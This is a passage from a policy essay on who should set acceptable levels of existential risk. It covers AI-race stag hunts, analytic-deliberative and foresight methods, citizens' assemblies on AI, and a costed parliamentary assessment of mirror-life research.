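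Embedded evaluators could learn much more than outsiders who test a finished product. They might see an alarming result before the company decides how to describe it. But Landemore and Tang object that evaluators can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government, when they are engaged by the companies and judge against limits the companies define. Suppose an evaluator finds a 1% chance of catastrophe and the company's limit is 2%. She can honestly report that the company is within its limit, even if the public would have tolerated only 0.1%.

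This objection combines two problems with different solutions. The first is that evaluators may depend on the company. Someone else can appoint and pay them, and they can have the right to publish without permission. The second is that even independent evaluators would need a limit on acceptable risk, and they have no more right than the company to choose it for everybody. The outside auditors in September's White House accord face this second problem too.

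Landemore and Tang think evaluators could at least help the companies trust one another. They compare the race to a stag hunt, in which hunters catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. The stag represents a shared slowdown, and the hare represents the lead a company gains by racing ahead. Suppose the stag is worth 10 to each hunter, the hare 6, and waiting in vain nothing. Waiting is then the better choice only if the chance that everyone else waits is above 60%. If a company has four rivals, each independently 85% likely to wait, the chance that all four wait is 52%, so even a company that would prefer a slowdown will race. If evaluators raise each rival's likelihood of waiting to 90%, the chance that all four wait rises to 66%, and waiting becomes the better choice.

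This works only if every company really prefers a shared slowdown to winning. If one of them values the lead at 12, it will race however much it trusts the others, and verification will only show that it is racing. The chief executives' statements are weak evidence of that preference, because it is easy to agree that everyone should slow down. Landemore and Tang also want a witness whom all sides would believe, and propose a global citizens' assembly for that role.

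### If a rival builds it anyway

With both the collider and frontier AI, the builders chose the assessors or wrote the limits, and the people at risk never agreed to them. Nobody could compensate the victims if either caused a global catastrophe.

The evidence of safety is much weaker for AI. Cosmic rays had already caused collisions close to those in the physicists' experiment countless times, and established theory gave strong reasons to expect no harm. There is no comparable natural evidence about superhuman AI. In the persuasion tournament, even the superforecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, about 190,000 times the CERN theorists' bound. That figure covers all AI over many decades, not one model, and nobody has shown that it is accurate. But the collider's defenders could argue that the real danger was far below their bound, and no AI company has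 as strong a safety case.

AI may bring much greater benefits than a collider, so people could reasonably accept more risk for it. Suppose advanced AI would save ten million lives a year. Delaying it by a year would then mean ten million more deaths, and, counting only people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. A company might do this calculation honestly and still overestimate the benefits, since it profits from them. Someone with an incurable disease and someone with young children may disagree about whether the delay is worthwhile without either being wrong.

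The parallel between Brookhaven and AI companies is weakest where rivals are concerned. If Brookhaven had waited, the Earth would have been no less safe and physicists would have learned some things later. CERN was planning experiments at higher energies, but it could have waited too. But if one AI company stops, another may build the same system. Suppose the system carries a 1% risk of catastrophe and there is a 90% chance that a rival will build it if the company refuses. Refusing then lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.9%. If the rival is less careful and its version would carry a 2% risk, refusing raises the risk to 1.8%, assuming that only one of them builds the system.

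That is a real reason to keep building, and it may sometimes be the right choice for a company that can't change what others do. But every company can say the same about its rivals, and each may overestimate its own caution. The 90% also depends partly on what the company does, because a company that races gives the others a reason to race. Even if building is the less dangerous option left to one company, it doesn't follow that the public has accepted the remaining 1%. A company that makes this argument sincerely should welcome a limit that binds both itself and its rivals.

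## What inclusive risk assessment would require

Setting such a limit requires both people who can estimate a danger and people with the standing to say how much of it is tolerable. These are usually different people, so someone has to bring them together at the right moments. Risk researchers have worked on this problem since the 1990s, mostly for hazards such as chemicals and waste, and two of their designs could be extended to existential risk.

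### Analysis and deliberation in turns

The National Academies' 1996 report *Understanding Risk* proposed what researchers now call the analytic-deliberative model. Analysis answers factual questions with systematic methods such as measurement and modelling. Deliberation deals with what those methods can't settle, including which questions to ask. The committee behind the report wanted the two to alternate throughout:

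1. Officials, scientists and affected people formulate the problem together.
2. They agree on how the process will run and who will take part.
3. They choose which options to compare and which outcomes to look at.
4. Analysts gather and interpret the evidence.
5. Everyone discusses what the evidence means and how uncertain it is, and the analysts write a summary for whoever decides.

People can return to an earlier step at any point. If a farmer asks at the last step how the hazard would affect soil, the analysts go back to the evidence. The committee wanted agencies to choose the right questions to study as well as do the science correctly, since even a flawless calculation may not address what the people affected want to know.

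The model is better suited to assessing the risks of a waste site than the risk of human extinction. Residents and businesses near a waste site are easy to find and often already organised. Extinction would affect everyone, and no organised group represents everyone, so organisers would need a random sample of people as well as the usual interest groups. The model also leaves the decision with the agency, which may listen carefully and still carry out its original plan.

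Connecting randomly selected citizens to the analysis is a separate problem. In the Climate Change Committee's *The role of deliberative public engagement in climate policy development* (2022), researchers at Lancaster University wrote that British climate policy had tended to rely on technical and economic analysis and on stakeholders with direct access to policymakers. Parliament and many local authorities had by then set up citizens' assemblies or juries, but it was still unclear how these might connect to established policymaking.

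### Renn's four classes

Ortwin Renn, a German sociologist, wrote a framework for the International Risk Governance Council in 2005 that widens participation as a problem gets harder. He sorts problems by what makes them difficult. The last column gives one possible placing of existential risks:

| Class | What makes it difficult | Who takes part | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Very little: the causes are known and people agree on the goal | Agency staff and those directly affected | No good fit; tracking large asteroids comes closest |
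| Complex | Many causes interact, but evidence could settle most disputes | Outside experts join the agency | An eruption large enough to cause worldwide famine |
| Uncertain | The evidence is too thin to settle the odds | Industry and affected groups join as well | An engineered pandemic |
| Ambiguous | People read the same evidence differently or want different things | The general public joins as well | Advanced AI |

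The classes fit questions better than hazards, because a single hazard can raise questions of different classes. Astronomers can use telescopes and the laws of motion to work out where a large asteroid is going, but whether any country should keep nuclear explosives ready to deflect one is a dispute about trust and power. Similarly, the likelihood of an engineered pandemic is an uncertain question, while which research to forbid is an ambiguous one.

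Most existential risks raise both kinds of question, so Renn's framework would usually recommend the widest participation, which makes it less useful for choosing between levels. It also gives a lot of power to whoever classifies the risks. Renn would give this task to a screening board of assessors, officials and major stakeholders. If the board classed a dangerous line of research as merely complex, outside experts would be consulted and the public might never hear of the question. The board could reduce this danger by publishing its reasons and letting outsiders ask for a wider process.

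### Storylines about the field's own future

Both designs start from a hazard that someone has already noticed. Participatory foresight, which means exploring possible futures with people beyond the usual specialists, can help find unnoticed hazards.

In *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk*, Beard, Cooke and colleagues (2023) used ParEvo, a method that co-author Rick Davies developed. A facilitator writes an opening paragraph, and each participant adds a possible next event. In each later round, every participant extends any existing storyline. A storyline branches if several people extend it and ends if nobody does. At the end, participants judge the surviving storylines, for instance by how likely and how desirable they are.

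The exercise was about the future of global risk research, especially the community around the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. That community often recommends foresight to others, and the team believed this was the community's first attempt to apply such methods to its own future. The paper's 14 authors included academics in Britain, Germany and Australia, and people from the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies and from Effective Giving, which advises donors.

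The team analysed the stories under three themes: conflict and rapprochement, who brings about change, and how the stories end. It concluded that the field needs ways to resolve conflicts, better plans for how its research might interact with actual risks, and more thought about its goals and how to tell whether it is meeting them. The first lesson fits the experience of co-author Luke Kemp, who lost friends and collaborators over *Democratising Risk*.

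These conclusions are useful, but they concern the needs of researchers, and an exercise centred on one research community is a weak test of what outsiders would add. The method is also biased, because people extend the stories that interest them and may abandon a dull but dangerous possibility in the second round. An organiser who wanted to find neglected hazards would have to review the abandoned storylines and ask why nobody continued them.

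### The Odyssean Process

*The Odyssean Process* (Odyssean Institute, 2023) combines three methods into one procedure for existential and other very complex risks. Experts scan the horizon for important trends and uncertainties. A citizens' assembly of about 100 people works out its values and possible solutions. Modellers then test those solutions with methods for decision making under deep uncertainty, where experts can't agree on the odds or even on the right model. The assembly makes the final recommendations.

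RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* describes such methods as a participatory process of "deliberation with analysis". Analysts don't predict a single future and optimise for it. They test each policy against many futures and look for one that does tolerably well in most of them. Suppose a country is deciding how much food to store in case a volcanic eruption ruins harvests. The table shows invented total costs, in billions of dollars, for the reserve and any damage:

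| Policy | No eruption | Moderate eruption | Severe eruption | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 0 | 40 | 200 | 130 |
| Medium reserve | 10 | 15 | 90 | 20 |
| Large reserve | 60 | 60 | 70 | 60 |

Regret is how much more a policy costs in a given future than the best policy for that future. The medium reserve is never more than $20 billion worse than the best choice, so it's the robust option, and nobody had to agree on the probability of an eruption. But someone who cares most about the worst case would prefer the large reserve, which costs $70 billion in a severe eruption, compared with $90 billion for the medium one. Choosing the rule is therefore a value judgement that belongs to the assembly. A drawback of ignoring probabilities is that a one-in-a-billion future can determine the answer as easily as a likely one.

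A commenter on the institute's forum post worried that if citizen deliberation depends on sophisticated models, whoever builds them could steer the result. In older forms of deliberation, ordinary members can follow the whole process and check one another. He suggested letting the assembly supervise the modelling, or having several teams provide competing models.

The institute answered that members of the public could first deliberate without seeing the experts' scan, so that it doesn't prime them before they have worked out their own values. They would then see the experts' findings, learn about the limits of the models, and revise their views. This deals well with priming, but a single team's hidden assumptions could still mislead people who had thought carefully about their values. Competing models would protect them better, though they would cost more than a single model.

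Withholding information can also make participants suspicious. For *Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing*, Dalgleish, Mestre and colleagues (2026) convened 48 residents of London and Hampshire to discuss a technology that turns fibre-optic cables into vibration sensors. The researchers began with examples at sea to avoid priming the residents about its uses in cities. The residents still raised relevant ideas, including some that scientists were already pursuing. However, a minority took the gaps in their information between workshops as evidence of a hidden agenda. An organiser who withholds the experts' scan should therefore tell members at the start that it exists, why they can't see it yet and when they will.

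Another commenter doubted whether the three components together would improve decisions enough to justify the time. The institute replied that an assembly takes a few months, that modelling can run alongside it, and that the aim is to prepare before a crisis. It also admitted that nobody had yet combined all three. Its first full attempt began in February 2026 with expert exercises on AI risk, followed by a UK citizens' assembly on AI that was due to finish in November. Comparing assembly members' recommendations before and after they saw the experts' work would help show what each part contributed.

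### Futures assemblies

None of these designs gives future people a representative. Tyler John and William MacAskill proposed "futures assemblies" in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021). These would be permanent citizens' assemblies with an explicit mandate to represent future generations. Members would be chosen by lot and wouldn't have to win the next election, so they could recommend expensive precautions whose benefits arrive after they leave.

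The mandate is also the main difficulty, because it fixes in advance how much a futures assembly cares about the distant future, while an ordinary assembly can discover how much its members care. That is acceptable if the futures assembly's job is to argue for future people before another body, as a lawyer argues for a client, but it would be harder to defend if the assembly could overrule everyone else. A government could ask both kinds of assembly to set a limit on the same risk. If their limits were close, the dispute over how much weight to give future people would hardly matter for that decision.

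### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In September 2026, Landemore and Tang proposed giving a citizens' assembly a role in the AI race itself. They describe a race among American companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. The race with China is the best excuse for the race among companies, because the main American argument against binding rules is that China would win.

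They see both races as stag hunts, in which each side would rather slow down together than race, but races because it doubts the others will slow down. This is why the two races have to be solved together. Suppose waiting is the better choice only when the chance that everyone else waits is above 60%. With four American rivals that are each 90% likely to wait, the chance is 66%, so waiting is better. Adding one Chinese rival that is 80% likely to wait lowers it to 52%, which makes racing better.

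Landemore and Tang think the solution is for an assembly to provide assurance rather than coercion. For its assurances to be believed, the assembly would have to represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. It would have no power to shut down a laboratory, so its influence would come from its credibility.

A month earlier, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had described how the world might build up to a global assembly in three tiers:

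1. Within months, AI companies use their chatbots to ask people everywhere what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models draft a text from the answers and show where regions differ.
2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Local and national assemblies, combined with referenda where possible, feed into a global citizens' assembly that can ratify, amend or replace the text. The UN would convene it.

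Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the text would not be enforceable in court, but governments and campaigners could cite it. Those who refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or supplies of chips.

Landemore acknowledges that chatbot users may not represent humanity and that the models would distort what people told them. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* of 25 AI models, some of which showed more secular or individualist values than any of the 88 countries in a world survey. She responds that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations built on them and corrected the exclusion. This argument is reasonable for rules that people can amend, but much weaker for a limit on extinction risk, because there may be no later generation to correct it.

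Other designs would give citizens more power over fewer companies. Democracy Without Borders reports that Landemore and John Tasioulas earlier suggested that a worldwide citizens' assembly could replace OpenAI's appointed board members or sit alongside them. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes that a council of 100 randomly selected Americans, serving two-year terms, choose three constitutions for AI models. Companies would have to train their models on one of the three to win certain federal contracts. Few companies would want to lose that business, so the council would have real leverage. But it would govern only how models behave and could not stop a company from building one, and other countries would have no say.

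The strongest objection to the stag hunt model is that the players may not want a shared slowdown. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed the industry's warnings as exaggerated, while China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition". China was partly responding to Amodei's call for continued limits on its access to advanced chips. Amodei also writes that democratic countries can't slow down by more than America's lead over China. A witness's credibility alone won't persuade a government that values its lead more than a shared slowdown.

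An assembly would also be poorly suited to judging compliance. A hundred people chosen by lot can't tell whether a data centre is training a forbidden model, so they would have to trust technical inspectors, and a suspicious rival might as well ask the inspectors directly. Ordinary people from many countries would be more credible judges of whether the limit is fair. Inspectors from several governments could then check who complies with it.

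Some critics object to assemblies taking this role. At the end of November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement on AI safety. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he insists that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?* attacks Landemore's broader wish to replace elected politicians with citizens, which the reviewer thinks would take the democracy out of the democratic idea. The objection has force within a democracy, where voters can remove a government but not an assembly, but much less for the majority of humanity, who live in autocracies and can't remove either.

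### Mirror life, decision by decision

Mirror life is a good test for these designs because the danger is grave, the science is unfamiliar and there is still time. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and that natural predators might not keep them in check. They thought building one was at least a decade away. They recommended against research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, but not against work on mirror molecules, which might make long-lasting drugs.

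Suppose the British parliament orders an assessment before deciding whether to permit research on whole mirror organisms. It could run like this:

| Decision | Who takes part | What may stay confidential | Who answers to whom | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a catastrophe? | An assembly of 100 people chosen by lot | Nothing | Parliament adopts the assembly's definition or explains why not | 2 months, £160,000 |
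| Which hazards should anyone examine? | The assembly and 20 experts in medicine, farming, ecology and security | Ways to build or misuse the organism | Experts explain to the assembly anything they leave out | 3 months, £160,000 |
| How likely are they? | 30 experts, including critics and people with no stake | A technical annex | Experts answer to independent reviewers with security clearance | 6 months, £240,000 |
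| What risk is acceptable? | The assembly | Nothing | Parliament adopts the limit or explains why not | The same 6 months, £160,000 |
| What should people do? | Parliament and the regulator, with comments from the assembly | Laboratories' security plans | Ministers answer to parliament and to a later review | 5 months, £80,000 |

These costs are rough estimates. Climate Assembly UK in 2020 had 108 members, met over six weekends and cost about £520,000, or roughly £400 per member per day. At that rate, 12 days with 100 people would cost £480,000. The remaining costs in the table are for experts' time, at £800 a day. A secretariat and an outside evaluation might add £300,000, bringing the total to about £1.1 million over 16 months.

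On the first decision, members would have to say whether only human deaths count. A mirror microbe that destroyed most forests but left nearly everyone alive would be a minor event if they do, but could be a catastrophe if damage to nature counts too. Many members would doubt that they had anything to contribute, as several people did on the panel that Dalgleish and colleagues convened. The researchers recommend telling members plainly that they are there for their values, experience and questions, not to become scientists.

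For the second, members would list their own worries before seeing the experts' list. A farmer might ask about wheat, and a patient about the drugs that a ban would delay. The list should also include response risks, such as secret research after a ban. The wording of any vote matters. On the sensing panel, many members gave surveillance a low priority although it worried them. The researchers suspect that some thought a vote for the topic would support surveillance rather than research into safeguards. "Which dangers should experts examine?" is therefore a safer question than "Which topics are your priorities?"

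The experts would then estimate the probabilities by the Delphi method, answering in both percentages and odds in case the format affects them as much as it affected lay people. They might estimate how likely permitted research is to lead to a disaster that kills four billion people within 20 years. Suppose their answers range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, with a median of 1 in 100,000. They would publish that range and their general reasons, and the cleared reviewers would check that the secret annex supports what they published.

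Members would set the acceptable risk before hearing these estimates, so that nobody could adjust the limit to get a preferred result. They would still need to know the benefits. Suppose mirror organisms would make possible drugs that chemists couldn't otherwise make, and that these drugs would save 10,000 lives a year. Over 20 years they would save 200,000 lives, but the expected deaths would exceed that number if the chance of disaster were above 1 in 20,000. An assembly that counted only these lives saved and lost might choose that figure as its limit, while one that also cared about humanity's survival would choose a lower one.

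The assembly would also have to set a standard of proof. With a limit of 1 in 20,000, the research passes if only the experts' median estimate has to be below the limit. It fails if the whole range of estimates has to be below it, because the top of the range is 20 times the limit. If nobody settles this in advance, whoever writes the final summary can decide the outcome.

For the last decision, Parliament could ban all mirror biology, ban whole organisms but allow molecules, license a few laboratories, or pause the work until a fixed date. It can refuse permission on Britain's behalf without exposing anyone abroad to a new danger, though it may deprive them of useful drugs. But 100 British people can't accept a worldwide risk for Kenyans or Brazilians, so a decision to permit the work should wait for agreement with other countries. Even a ban would achieve little unless other countries did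 the same.

Two years later, a newly drawn assembly could check whether ministers had kept to the limit. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* describes such reviews, along with setting values and acceptable risk, as the work that assemblies do best.

### Secrecy and delay

The same author would keep technical investigations of AI incidents away from assemblies, because assemblies are slow and lack the expertise, and because sharing the details could create information hazards. The mirror-life procedure deals with secrecy by asking members only questions they can answer without the dangerous details, such as how many deaths would count as a catastrophe.

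The public would still have to trust the people who see the annex, and would have little reason to believe the reviewers if they all came from the laboratories concerned. Parliament could include known opponents of the research among the reviewers and let two or three assembly members get clearance to see the annex. These members couldn't judge the biology, but they could report whether the reviewers had disagreed and whether the published summary included the disagreement.

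Sixteen months is fast enough for mirror life if the scientists' estimate of at least a decade is right. It's too slow for AI if each assessment covers a single model, because companies may release several new ones in that time. An assembly could instead set a limit for all models above a certain capability, and evaluators could apply it to each new one. Under the AI post's proposal for emergencies, assemblies would help decide beforehand what officials may do. Officials could then act within hours and answer for their actions afterwards.

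*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of having randomly selected citizens govern advanced AI, suggests parallel juries on topics such as safety and jobs, each able to reconvene quickly. It cites ten European Citizens' Panels, with around 2,000 randomly selected members in total, as proof that citizens can deliberate across a continent. The panels do show this, but they don't show that a jury could keep up with AI.

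An assembly can also come too early. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* imagines a world assembly on the environment in the early 1970s that put air pollution first and left climate change for the long term. Governments might have cited that verdict for decades. It predicts that AI safety wouldn't come up by default in most countries' assemblies today. Giving every recommendation an expiry date would limit the damage, as it does with emergency powers.

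### Capture and cancellation

Random selection protects an assembly from capture less fully than supporters often say. It makes members hard to bribe or lobby in advance, since nobody knows who they'll be, but it doesn't protect the agenda. Deliberative Democracy Digest's *The Democratic Odyssey* gives an example from a European assembly project unrelated to the Odyssean Institute. The organisers, acting in good faith, grouped food systems, migration and global shocks into one cluster for a vote, and migration was the preferred topic in it. They acknowledge that the vote might well have gone differently if they had put migration with security or AI.

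To address this, the organisers documented their agenda decisions online, which lets outsiders object, but usually after the vote. A stronger safeguard would be to group the topics in two different ways, give each version to half the members, and compare the results. If global shocks ranked first in one version and far down in the other, the organisers would know that their grouping had determined the ranking.

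Funding can also give AI companies influence over public participation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* notes that ideas about random selection and deliberation have inspired these companies to fund research on AI and democracy. Landemore's first tier would go further and run on the companies' own chatbots, though the companies have a large stake in the answers. She wants the UN to ensure that a process started by technology companies doesn't end up belonging to them. It would be safer if an independent body also wrote the questions, kept the raw answers and had several rival models summarise them.

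Recruitment can unintentionally skew an assembly. The sensing panel kept 48 of its 50 recruits to the end, but it still had too few people from lower social grades and, in Hampshire, from ethnic minorities. If those groups tolerate less risk than others, a risk limit set by such a panel will be too high. Organisers can spend more on recruiting them, and can publish how the limit would change if these groups were properly represented.

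Even a well-designed assembly may be cancelled before it reports, as happened recently in Geneva and elsewhere. A law could help by fixing the dates and budget in advance and requiring the government to answer the recommendations by a deadline. A later parliament could repeal the law, but only in public. A global assembly has no parliament to pass such a law. Funding from foundations could keep any single government from stopping it, but donors would then decide which questions it considers.
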